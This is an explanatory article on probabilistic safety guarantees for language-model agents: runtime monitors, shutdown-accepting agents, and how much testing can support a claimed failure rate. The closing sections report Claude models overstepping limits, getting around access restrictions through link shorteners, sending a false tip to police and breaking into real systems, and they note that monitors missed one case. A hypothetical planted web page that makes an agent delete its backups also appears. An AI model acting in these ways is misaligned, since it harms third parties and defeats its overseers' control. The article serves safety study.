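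Undetectable errors soon cause most failures. Suppose one error in ten is a type the agent never notices, such as a false assumption in its instructions, and the agent repairs the other nine with r = 0.5. If the two types occur independently, then within 1,000 steps about 28% of runs can no longer reach a safe state, nearly all because of the unnoticed errors. Detecting the other errors faster would hardly reduce the 28%.

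Repair cannot help when a single action immediately destroys the way back, like the call that deleted the PocketOS database together with its backups. If every step also carries the careful step's risk of immediate loss, 11.3% of 1,000-step runs lose the way back with r = 0.5. Repairing every other error perfectly only lowers this to the careful agent's 9.5%. Only a check before the action or a backup the agent cannot delete can reduce that part of the risk.

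## Probabilistic guarantees proposed for language-model agents

Checking an action before an agent takes it requires an estimate of the action's risk, but nobody knows the transition probabilities for a language-model agent. Some researchers learn a probability model from recorded runs and use it to predict problems. Another proposal is to prove that an agent with the right goals will accept being shut down.

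Probabilistic guarantees for language-model agents are rare. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing safe behaviour in agents. Only one, on a monitor called ProbGuard, had a probabilistic foundation. They later repeated their searches and found ten earlier papers the review had missed, including AgentGuard, which also relies on a probability model. They judged that runtime monitors give guarantees only for single steps or short horizons.

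### Learning a Markov chain from recorded runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025) starts with *abstraction*, in which an engineer writes a few yes-or-no questions that matter for safety. For a household agent, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. The answers together form an abstract state, so three questions give at most eight states. The engineer also marks the unsafe states and the transitions that cannot happen, such as a car arriving safely after it has crashed.

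In the next stage, *learning*, the system counts how often one abstract state follows another in recorded runs. In the stove example, the agent went from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" in 31 of 184 transitions, or about 17%. The system then adds one imaginary observation to every transition the engineer allows, so that an event missing from the records does not get a probability of zero. In a state with 30 observations and three allowed successors, each successor gets a probability of at least 1/33, or about 3%.

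The result is a Markov chain, which is like a Markov decision process without actions, because its probabilities already include the agent's choices.

During a run, the *query* stage finds the current abstract state and the probability that a run continuing from there never reaches an unsafe state. Computing this probability took 430 milliseconds per decision in the household tests. Because the chain stays fixed, the system can compute the values for all states in advance, which cut the delay to under 50 milliseconds for models of up to 32 states.

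The last stage is *intervention*. The operator sets a threshold θ, the lowest acceptable chance of staying safe. If θ is 0.9 and the chain predicts 0.86, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The agent can ignore the warning, which contains the rule at risk, the current state and the evidence for the prediction.

### Household tasks and simulated driving

Wang and Wei tested the monitor on simulated household tasks using a GPT-4o-mini agent. They learned each task's chain from 30 recorded runs.

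| Monitor | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The warnings kept most of the useful work and removed about two thirds of the unsafe outcomes. However, 14.1% of outcomes were still unsafe, more than the 10% limit that a threshold of 0.9 suggests.

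With halting, the threshold limits the risk of a whole run, provided that the chain is exact and halting is harmless. If the predicted risk at the start is at most 10%, the agent would be unsafe in at most 10% of runs without any monitor, and halting some runs can't increase that figure. If the predicted risk at the start is higher, the monitor halts the agent at once, which probably explains some of the lost work at θ = 0.9. A δ-shield lets risk build up because it assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later, whereas the chain predicts what the agent usually does.

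Warnings have no such guarantee, because they are meant to change the agent's behaviour and the chain describes an agent that never received them. Halting can also leave the environment in an unsafe state. If the agent halts with the stove on, the monitor would need to start a backup policy that turns the stove off.

The other tests used Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written rules and contains no language model. The monitor warned of every violation in seven simulated scenarios. At θ = 0.3, the only setting without false alarms on safe drives, the monitor does not react until the predicted risk of a violation reaches 70%, and in three scenarios its warning came less than a second before the violation. At θ = 0.5 the false-alarm rate was 75%. At θ = 0.7 it was 100%, though six of the seven warnings came at least 13 seconds ahead.

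### What the sample-size guarantee covers

Wang and Wei also prove that, with enough recorded runs, the predicted probability is within ε of the true one with confidence at least 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, they calculated that the household chains needed between 530 and 100,000 runs. For driving, a weaker guarantee that covers only the one property the monitor checks needed between 185 and 1,016. The experiments used 30 runs per chain, so none of the tested chains had the guarantee. Wang and Wei say they chose a small number on purpose, to see whether the monitor would help with realistic amounts of data.

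Even a chain with the guarantee would be too imprecise for a 1% risk budget, since an error of 0.1 is ten times the budget.

The requirement varies so much because a small error in one transition can grow over a run. In the driving chains, the car stays in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, and Wang and Wei found that errors could grow by a factor of 10 million to 100 million. This made the stronger guarantee impractical for driving. A software agent that stays in much the same state for a long time would have the same problem.

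The guarantee also assumes that the abstract state contains everything relevant to what happens next. Suppose the database agent takes 1,000 careful steps and then stops, and the abstraction records only Clean, Safe stop and Stuck. In 9.6% of runs the agent ends in Stuck, so the chain predicts a 9.6% risk whenever the agent is in Clean. That is right at the start, but just before the final stop the true risk is 0.1%. More recorded runs would not correct this, and the engineer would have to add the number of remaining steps to the state. Wang and Wei acknowledge that their guarantee does not cover errors from a poor abstraction.

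As with a shield, the engineer could mark every state outside the recoverable set R_q as unsafe, and the chain would then estimate the staying probability p. The chain could not estimate the return probability q, because it records what the agent does and a working agent seldom aborts. The engineer would have to estimate q by testing the backup policy separately.

### When the agent or its task changes

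A chain describes how an agent behaved on the tasks in its recorded runs. A new model, prompt or tool can change any of the transition probabilities. ProbGuard doesn't update its chains during use, and Wang and Wei leave updating to future work.

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps updating its model of the agent during deployment, on the grounds that a proof made beforehand may stop holding once the agent meets the real world. The model is a Markov decision process, learned from the agent's tool calls, whose actions are those calls and whose states are stages of work that the developer defines. A model checker regularly recomputes chosen probabilities, and the operator can set thresholds that trigger an alarm or an automatic response. Koohestani tested it as a proof of concept on RepairAgent, which fixes software bugs, using states such as "understand the bug" and "try to fix the bug",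 but did not measure any effect on safety.

Updating is slow for rare, permanent failures. Suppose the model contains 100,000 careful steps, of which ten led to Stuck, and a new version of the agent raises the risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. After 1,000 more steps, about ten more runs have ended in Stuck, so the updated estimate is 20 in 101,000, about a fiftieth of the true risk. Starting a fresh model for each new version would avoid the lag, but it would begin with no data.

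*TriCEGAR* (2026) learns from the agent's logs which distinctions matter, so no one has to define the states by hand. It then computes quantities such as the highest chance of success and the lowest chance of failure. Both are best cases over the agent's choices, so neither can support a safety guarantee about what the agent will actually do.

Blocking an agent's actions can change its behaviour too. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents carrying out transactions. The agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly in most settings, because they found other unsafe routes. A model learned from unblocked runs would have little data on those routes.

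### Bounding the risk when the facts are uncertain

Some risk comes from uncertainty about current facts, such as whether a file contains secrets. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for this kind of risk. Before each tool call, the monitor computes an upper bound on the probability that the call would break a policy, given everything the agent has read and done, and blocks the call if the bound is above a threshold.

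In one example, an agent is about to send text to an outside service. The text draws on two messages, and a classifier gives one a 45% chance of containing confidential information and the other a 25% chance. A monitor that tested each message separately against a 50% threshold would allow the call. The chance that at least one message is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, but it can be anywhere from 45% to 70% depending on how they are related. A monitor that assumes nothing about this relation must use the union bound of 70%, so it blocks the call.

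For longer chains of tool calls, the exact worst case comes from a linear program whose size grows exponentially with the number of uncertain facts. Solko-Breslin and colleagues solve a smaller problem that tracks only how pairs of facts vary together. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so the approximation can block calls that the exact calculation would allow, but not the reverse. On benchmarks for agents that use a terminal or other tools, their method balanced security and useful work better than earlier methods.

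The error rates of the classifiers and tools must come from tests, and the proof assumes that an attacker cannot raise them. The threshold limits the risk of a whole run only if the policy covers the whole run. If the policy covers only the proposed call, ten calls with a 5% risk each have a total risk of about 40% if the risks are independent, and up to 50% if they are not.

### An agent designed to accept shutdown

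A *corrigible* agent lets people correct it or shut it down and does not try to prevent or provoke the shutdown. An agent that maximizes a single reward has a reason to resist shutdown whenever it expects more reward from continuing. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single reward with five separate goals.

In each round of Nayebi's model, the agent can act without asking, propose an action and wait for a person's approval, or switch itself off. It receives five scores:

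| Goal | Score in one round |
|---|---|
| Defer to people | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off |
| Keep the off-switch working | minus the change in the expected chance that the switch works |
| Tell the truth | +1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise |
| Avoid lasting effects | minus the average change in a set of other measures, such as whether the power supply still works |
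| Do the task | between −B and B |

The agent maximizes the sum of the scores, with weights α₁ > α₂ > α₃ > α₄ > α₅. The weights must also be far enough apart. If an agent that was about to act without approval waits instead, it gains 2α₁ on the first goal. It loses at most 2α₃ + α₄ + 2Bα₅ on the others, and nothing on the second goal, because waiting leaves the switch alone. The difference is the *margin*

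Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅.

If Δ₁ is positive, the best policy always waits. Similar margins apply to lying (Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅) and to lasting effects (Δ₃, which is at most α₄ − 2Bα₅). For example, with B = 1 and weights of 8, 5, 4, 3 and 1, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. Nayebi proves that if all three are positive, the best policy in a single round waits for approval, leaves the switch working, tells the truth and avoids lasting effects.

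A real agent learns its goals imperfectly, so Nayebi allows two errors. The model error ε_model is the largest difference between the learned and the true total score, and the control error ε_ctrl is how far the agent's average score falls short of the best possible. Every violation costs at least the margin, so an agent that is close to the best score can't commit many:

P(violation in one round) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

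With the example weights and both errors at 0.001, the bound is 0.8%.

Nayebi's summary describes the goals as learned to within a mean-squared error, but the theorem requires a limit on the error in every possible history. Tests can measure average error but can't easily rule out a large error in a rare situation, which may be when the off-switch is needed most.

### Why the bound fails over many rounds

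The theorem for T rounds uses a discount factor γ, so that a point earned t rounds from now counts γ^t. An agent might then accept a loss now for higher scores later. No round's total can exceed B_max = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅ in size, so the later rounds can be worth at most

ε₀ = 2B_max × γ / (1 − γ)

to the agent, and each margin must be larger than ε₀. Nayebi then obtains

P(any violation in T rounds) ≤ (ε_ctrl + 4ε_model/(1 − γ)) × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1)),

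where C is the sum of 1/(Δ − ε₀) over the three margins.

The margins can meet this condition only if the discount factor γ is below one half, which is lower than ordinary discount factors. This is because Δ₁ is less than 2α₁, which is less than 2B_max, so Δ₁ can exceed ε₀ only if γ/(1 − γ) is below 1. Nayebi notes this limit and suggests clipping the rewards when γ is larger. But clipping every round's total to the same range also caps what the agent can gain by behaving well in the current round, so later rounds can still outweigh that gain.

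The third margin, Δ₃, puts a stricter limit on γ. Δ₃ is less than α₄, while B_max is more than 4α₄ because the first three weights are all larger than the fourth. Δ₃ can therefore exceed ε₀ only if 8γ/(1 − γ) is below 1, so γ must be below 1/9, compared with Nayebi's figure of 1/3. For the example weights, γ must be below 1/43. At a discount factor of 1/9, an outcome two rounds ahead counts for about 1% as much as a present one, so the agent hardly plans at all.

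The last factor in the bound grows as γ shrinks, so it must be larger than the values in this table.

| Rounds | Factor at γ = 1/2 | Factor at γ = 1/9 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 7,381 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 436 million |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1.5 × 10^18 |

Guaranteeing a risk of at most 1% over 20 rounds would require the rest of the formula to be below 10^−8 even at γ = 1/2, and below 10^−20 at γ = 1/9.

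A better proof could not remove this growth, because discounting gives very little weight to what happens late in a run. Suppose γ = 0.1, the control error is 0.001, and a violation carries a penalty of 50 points in the round where it occurs. In the sixth round, the discounted penalty is only 50 × 0.1⁵ = 0.0005. The agent could commit the violation in the sixth round of every run and still be within the permitted error.

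Two further parts of the theorem give only weak guarantees. One concerns a meter of lost human control that runs from 0 to 1. If no violation occurs, the chance that the meter passes a level λ within T rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2T)). For λ = 0.9 and 20 rounds, this bound is 98%. The barrier-certificate argument would give a tighter bound. If a meter can't go below 0 and never rises on average, its chance of passing 0.9 in any number of rounds is at most its starting value divided by 0.9.

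The other part guarantees that people benefit overall if the errors are small enough. The permitted error is proportional to g − B, where g is the lowest average task score in any safe situation. No task score can exceed B, so the permitted error is at most zero.

### What survives of the shutdown result

The single-round theorem still holds, and engineers could apply it to each round. If an agent judges each round by that round's score alone, and its errors are small in every round, the union bound limits the risk over T rounds to T times the single-round bound, so the limit grows linearly instead of exponentially. With the example weights, a 1% risk over 1,000 rounds would require ε_ctrl + 4ε_model to be at most 0.000006. The task score could include an estimate of long-term value, as long as it stays between −B and B, so the agent need not ignore the future entirely.

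Such a bound would cover the agent's willingness to stop, but not whether stopping leads to a safe state. In Nayebi's model, switching off always leads to the shutdown state. An agent in Half-done, however, could obey a stop order at once and still end in Stuck 5% of the time. The return probability would have to come from the recursion or from tests. An operator could then combine the risk that the agent doesn't stop with the risk that it stops but can't return to a safe state.

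### Why nobody can check every agent for ever

Nayebi's theorems concern agents that keep their five goals. Because an attacker might replace those goals, Nayebi also shows that no general checker can decide, for every agent, whether it would ever misbehave.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer it correctly for every program. For any program, one can build an agent that runs it step by step, does nothing else in the meantime, and misbehaves if the program finishes. A checker that could always tell whether an agent will ever misbehave could therefore tell whether any program finishes, which Turing proved impossible.

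This rules out a checker that is right about every agent over unlimited time. Engineers may still be able to prove that a particular agent is safe, and the result doesn't apply to finite models, where repeatedly deleting states finds the answer. A shield also avoids the problem, since its guarantee holds whatever program chooses the actions.

Nayebi states that, with a limit of H steps, a checker can efficiently decide whether the chance of misbehaviour is zero. The method simulates the agent many times, adds random noise to each result to protect private data, and declares the agent safe if the average share of failures is below one quarter.

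That test can't show that the probability of misbehaviour is zero. Given enough runs, it accepts any agent whose chance of misbehaviour within H steps is below 25%. If ending in Stuck counted as misbehaviour, the careful database agent would pass the test for H = 1,000 despite its 9.5% chance of failure. Simulations can still estimate the chance of failure to within a stated error. A lower cut-off with more runs would make the test stricter, but it couldn't prove that the chance is zero.

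## What evidence can support a promised probability

A bound based on test data needs a confidence level as well as a probability, because an agent that fails on average once in 5,000 runs will usually complete 1,000 runs without a failure, as a perfect agent would. At 95% confidence, a system that violates the bound would produce results as good as those observed at most 5% of the time.

### The rule of three

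Suppose an abort fails with an unknown probability f, and engineers rehearse it n times, independently and under the same conditions. All n rehearsals succeed with probability (1 − f)^n. The largest f that still gives a clean record a 5% chance satisfies

(1 − f)^n = 0.05.

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small f the logarithm of 1 − f is about −f. So nf ≈ 3, or

f ≈ 3/n.

If engineers see no failures in n rehearsals, the *rule of three* lets them claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 rehearsals. If some rehearsals fail, the bound is a larger multiple of 1/n.

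| Failures seen | Bound at 95% confidence | Bound at 99% confidence | Trials needed to support 0.3% at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 4.6/n | 1,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 6.6/n | 1,580 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 8.4/n | 2,100 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 13.1/n | 3,500 |

Drug makers use the same rule when a trial shows no case of a feared side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators require the rule, which first appeared in the medical literature in 1975. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, for any count of zero, how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, and how many patients they studied and for how long.

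The trials must also be independent. If engineers rehearse an abort 100 times in each of ten situations, and the abort either always works or always fails in a given situation, they have only ten independent trials. If every rehearsal succeeded, the evidence would then support a failure rate of at most about 26%, not 0.3%.

High confidence matters as much as a low probability. Suppose an operator reads 95% confidence as a 95% chance that the bound of 0.3% holds, and assumes the abort will fail if it doesn't. The chance of a failed abort could then be as high as 5.3%, nearly all of it from the possibility that the bound is wrong. To bring this below 1% with the same bound, the operator would need 99.3% confidence, which takes about 1,650 rehearsals without a failure.

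### How errors in a model add up

Engineers must estimate a model's transition probabilities from data, and small errors add up over a run. Let η be the largest error in the model's probability of any single-step event, across all states and actions. Then, for any policy, the model's probability that an N-step run succeeds is wrong by at most Nη.

The proof starts with a run that follows the model at every step, then replaces the model with the real system one step at a time, beginning with the first. Each replacement moves at most η of probability between the outcomes of one step. The chance of success from each outcome is between 0 and 1, so the replacement changes the overall chance of success by at most η. The N replacements together change it by at most Nη.

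If the real risk of a careful step were 0.0002 instead of 0.0001, η would be 0.0001, and the true chance of ending in Stuck over 1,000 steps would be 18.1% instead of the model's 9.5%. The difference of 8.6 percentage points is close to the limit of 10.

Keeping the error below 0.3% over 10,000 steps requires an η of at most 3 in 10 million. If an action has never failed in the data, estimating its risk that precisely takes 10 million trials by the rule of three. If it fails one time in 10,000, as the careful step does, the estimate takes about four billion.

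Making sure that the model errs on the cautious side is much easier. If the careful step fails 100 times in a million trials, its risk is below 0.000118 with 95% confidence. A shield that uses this upper bound blocks some work unnecessarily, but at that confidence level it does not understate the risk.

### A shield that relaxes as it learns

*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) builds a shield on this principle. The method starts with the transition graph, which lists the possible outcomes of each action but not their probabilities. As the agent acts, a program counts the outcomes and calculates a range for each probability. A *robust* shield uses the worst probabilities within these ranges, and an *optimistic* one uses the best. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is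 20%, the robust shield blocks the action and the optimistic one allows it.

At first the ranges are wide, so the robust shield treats nearly every action as dangerous. It allows more actions as the ranges narrow. However, the agent can't collect data on an action that the shield always blocks. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield and choose any action at random on 5% of its steps. This helped it find better routes in two of their five tasks, but the shield therefore does not limit the risk during learning.

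Only one of the three methods tried for estimating the probabilities gives a guarantee after a finite number of trials. It uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. For the database agent, about 26,500 trials of each action that can fail would estimate every risk to within one percentage point, with 90% confidence for all of them together. Estimating every risk to within 0.01 percentage points would take 265 million trials of each. In the experiments, the ranges this method gives sometimes stayed too wide to be useful. The default method uses ranges that narrow faster and approach the true values in the long run, but it has no guarantee at any particular time.

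Brorholt and colleagues ran each setting 100 times on five simulated tasks. The default shield allows an action if the agent could then keep its risk over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. If no action passes, it allows any action whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest. The final policies reached an unsafe state in 0% to 4.5% of episodes in four tasks, but in 8.3% when avoiding another aircraft. The rate could exceed 5% because the shield doesn't count risks the agent has already taken and often found no action that passed the test. The shield also had more data on one mediocre route in the aircraft task, which made the alternatives look more dangerous, so the agent stayed on that route.

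The result also depends on how far ahead the shield looks. In the gravity task, an agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses once between a safe road and a riskier, more rewarding one, then follows that road for 100 steps.

| Steps the shield looks ahead | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward | Crossroads: unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
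| 6 | 47.1% | 24.61 | 40.1% |
| 25 | 21.5% | 22.16 | 40.1% |
| 75 | 6.9% | 13.55 | 40.1% |
| 100 | 4.0% | 8.27 | 0% |
| 200 | 1.5% | 1.24 | 0% |

In crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead did no better than no shield. In gravity, the unshielded agent reached an unsafe state in 99.2% of episodes.

The method assumes that the transition graph is complete and that the probabilities don't change over time.

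### Certifying safety from samples

Wu and colleagues, whose theorem links permanent safety to robust invariant sets, also give a procedure for certifying permanent safety when nobody knows how likely each disturbance is. It has three stages:

1. Compute a robust invariant set inside the safe set. This requires the system's equations and the range of possible disturbances, but no samples.
2. Record M disturbances. Search for a function h that is zero or negative outside the safe set and grows by at least a fixed factor at every step outside the invariant set, for every recorded disturbance.
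3. Calculate K, the largest number of steps for which h can keep growing before it passes its maximum. A run on which h grows at every step must reach the invariant set within K steps.

A disturbance that was not in the sample might not make h grow. Wu and colleagues prove that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, it does so with probability at least 1 − ε from every certified state, provided that

M ≥ (2/ε) × (ln(1/δ) + m),

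where m is the number of coefficients the search can adjust. The run then reaches the invariant set safely with probability at least (1 − ε)^K, and it stays there.

Like the rule of three, this formula requires a number of trials proportional to 1/ε. It includes m because a function with many adjustable coefficients can fit a small sample by accident. For a polynomial of degree 4 in two coordinates, m is 15, and the computer version of the method adjusts one more number. At 99.9% confidence, that version needs 1,528 samples for ε = 3% and would need about 46 million for ε at one in a million.

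Wu and colleagues tested the procedure on nine simulated systems, one of which had six dimensions. They measured what share of the safe set they could certify as having at least an 80% chance of permanent safety. The share ranged from 19% to 98%, and in every system it was larger than the share a worst-case method could certify, which ranged from 6.5% to 89%. The calculations took between 23 seconds and 16 minutes. In a model of two interacting species, h grew in more than 99.6% of simulated steps, while the certificate required 97%.

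The procedure assumes that the equations are exact and that future disturbances are independent and come from the same source as the samples. It also assumes that the range of disturbances is right, which 1,528 samples can hardly test. If no sample falls outside the range, the rule of three shows only that less than about 0.2% of disturbances do, and even a one-in-a-million disturbance could push the system out of the invariant set.

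Engineers must also count failed attempts. If they draw new samples until the procedure issues a certificate, each attempt adds up to 0.1% to the chance of a wrong certificate, so a hundred attempts can reduce the confidence from 99.9% to as low as 90%.

### A 1% budget for a run of 10,000 steps

Neither method fits a language-model agent well, because nobody can list every outcome of its actions or write down its equations. Direct tests are still possible. Suppose an operator wants to promise that an agent will be able to return to a safe state throughout a 10,000-step run, with a total risk of at most 1%. The operator might divide the budget like this:

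| Source of failure | Share of the budget | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| The agent drifts out of the recoverable set | 0.4% | 750 flawless runs, or 7.5 million steps |
| The agent is in the set, but the abort fails | 0.3% | 1,000 flawless rehearsals |
| The model or the test differs from real use | 0.3% | An error of at most 3 in 10 million per step |

By the union bound, the total risk is at most the sum of the shares, even if the failures are related. The first two rows each use the rule of three at 95% confidence, so the operator can be only 90% confident that both bounds hold. For 95% confidence that both hold, the agent would need about 920 flawless runs and 1,230 flawless rehearsals.

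At ten seconds per step, 7.5 million steps take about two and a half years, or nine days on 100 copies of the agent. The operator can't replace the 750 long runs with 75,000 runs of 100 steps unless the hazard stays constant during a run.

The real agent must also be much better than the limit, or it will probably fail the test. An agent that becomes unable to return to a safe state in exactly 0.4% of runs would get through 750 runs without a failure 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its true risk must be about one in 7,100 per run. The database agent's stop command, which fails one time in a thousand, has a 37% chance of passing 1,000 rehearsals. If the operator decides in advance to run 2,100 rehearsals and accept up to two failures, the command has a 65% chance of passing, and passing gives the same bound.

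The recoverable set also requires a high return probability in every state, but a thousand flawless rehearsals from a mixture of states support a bound only on the average. Suppose nine in ten rehearsals start in Clean and the rest start in Half-done, where the agent can only press "stop". The average failure rate is then about 0.6%, but a supervisor who always intervenes during a change would see 5%. To support the 0.3% limit for both states, the operator needs 1,000 flawless rehearsals from each.

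Ending each long run with an abort would test both risks together and need fewer runs in total. About 430 runs without a failure would support the combined risk of 0.7%. But this tests aborts only at the end of a run, and a supervisor could order one at any time.

No practical test can support the last 0.3%. Checking that an action's risk is below 3 in 10 million would take 10 million flawless trials of that action, and those trials might differ from real use. An operator who includes the 0.3% is therefore relying on judgement.

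### A thousand runs at 1% each

If the operator carries out 1,000 runs and each uses its full 1% risk budget, about ten will fail on average. If the runs are independent, the chance that none fails is 0.004%. To keep the chance of any failure below 1%, the operator would need a risk of one in 100,000 per run, and supporting that with tests would take 300,000 runs without a failure, or three billion steps.

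The operator can also use these runs as evidence. A thousand runs without a failure would support a bound of 0.3% per run, as long as someone checks that each agent could still return to a safe state. The operator will not have that evidence until those runs are finished.

### What safety engineers learned about very small probabilities

Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear reactors have faced the same arithmetic with much lower limits on failure. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, limits the probability of failure on demand for functions that rarely have to act, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour for functions that act often or continuously. An emergency stop falls under the first limit and drift under the second. At the strictest level, the limits are one failure in 10,000 demands and one in 100 million hours.

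The example budget is much looser. An abort that fails 0.3% of the time would meet the second-lowest of the standard's four levels. If each step takes ten seconds, a 0.4% chance of drifting in 10,000 steps works out to about 1.4 failures per 10,000 hours, which is 14 times the limit for the lowest level.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reports that the rule for civil aircraft was less than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, excluding software faults. Littlewood and Strigini consider this limit reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure, and each aircraft has many critical systems. But by the rule of three, showing by testing alone that a system meets this limit would take three billion failure-free hours, or about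 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

Littlewood and Strigini also show that finding and fixing faults gives diminishing returns. In tests of one command and control system, the estimated average time between failures rose from 289 to 1,054 units as engineers fixed faults. Total testing time was 22 times the estimate at the first figure and about 70 times the estimate at the second. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, leaving rarer ones that are harder to find. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

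A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need a long failure-free period after each fix before they can trust it. The same is true of any update to an agent, so the 750 flawless runs of the old version are not direct evidence about the new one.

Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back on this debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, note that Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA had shared their concerns. Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's original paper. Backup systems don't remove the difficulty. Two stop commands that each fail one time in a thousand will both fail one time in a million only if their failures are independent, and testing the one-in-a-million rate directly would take about three million trials.

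Faster computers later made much longer simulated tests possible, so the main doubt became whether the test program and its judgement of success were correct. Littlewood and Strigini also rejected the fixed limits that other writers had attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They argue that what engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence and the confidence they want. Standards have not settled how much reliability testing can show. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but recognises that it is very difficult to show extremely high reliability this way.

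Some practitioners refuse to assign probabilities to design faults because they think it wastes resources and encourages self-deception. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the uncertainty remains whether or not engineers put a number on it. They see a benefit in calculating, before a system enters service, that there is little ground for confidence in it. Regulators can then set a looser limit for the system's early life and openly debate whether society accepts the risk.

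Proofs and careful design can support a probability that the system has no faults at all, and that probability doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. For example, an agent with a known failure risk of one in a million per step and an agent that is 99% likely to have no risk at all each have at most about a 1% chance of failing over 10,000 steps. Over a million steps, the first has a 63% chance of failing, while the second still has at most a 1% chance.

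### Conditions that no test included

All the bounds above describe the test conditions. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) gives examples of what can happen outside them. Anthropic's model Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It also got around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to avoid limits in its web-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) describes one case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide.

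Anthropic reports that the real-world impact was minimal. The cases show how a model of the environment can leave out something important, though not how often agents become unable to return to a safe state. If an engineer models web browsing as reading, the model has no state for "the police have received a false tip", and stopping the agent does not withdraw the tip. The link-shortening cases are a problem for any shield that relies on a complete list of outcomes, as the one by Brorholt and colleagues does. The engineer would have listed a blocked page as unreachable, but the agent found a way to reach it.

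Anthropic's earlier investigation of more serious incidents shows how much a failure rate can depend on the situation. Claude models had broken into real systems during cybersecurity exercises, after a configuration error left them connected to the internet. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of runs, but missed a group that also had internet access. It later found a fourth incident in that group, widened the search to 481 million records, and found no others as severe. Four incidents in 481 million records is fewer than one in 100 million, but few of those records involved an exercise in which the model had mixed evidence about whether its targets were real and no permitted way to succeed. When Anthropic recreated such an exercise, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

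The tests before release had never included this combination. If it occurred in one run in a thousand, 750 test runs would have a 47% chance of missing it. The example budget allows 0.3% for model error. A condition that makes the agent fail 80% of the time would exceed that allowance if it occurred in more than one run in 267.

A clean record is also weaker evidence if monitoring can miss failures. Anthropic found that one set of its monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated.

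Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers a separate case, in which the UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately enabled and without the cybersecurity safeguards of released models. The model took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs. The data support a rate of between about 10% and 36% for that exercise, but they don't give a rate for ordinary use, where the tasks and safeguards differ.

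Attackers make random testing even less informative. Suppose one web page in ten million contains text that makes an agent delete its backups, and the agent reads one page per step. Then 7.5 million test steps would miss the text about half the time, and the risk in an ordinary run would be only 0.1%. An attacker who knows the text can raise the risk to nearly 100% by putting it on a page the agent is about to read. The rule of three can't bound this risk, because the attacker chooses the conditions rather than drawing them at random.

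In these cases, making an outcome impossible can be more effective than estimating its probability. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. If the cutoff works, a test agent can't submit a form to a real police department, however it behaves. The operator must still show that the cutoff works, but engineers can examine that directly, and it is a narrower question than how the agent will behave in every situation.
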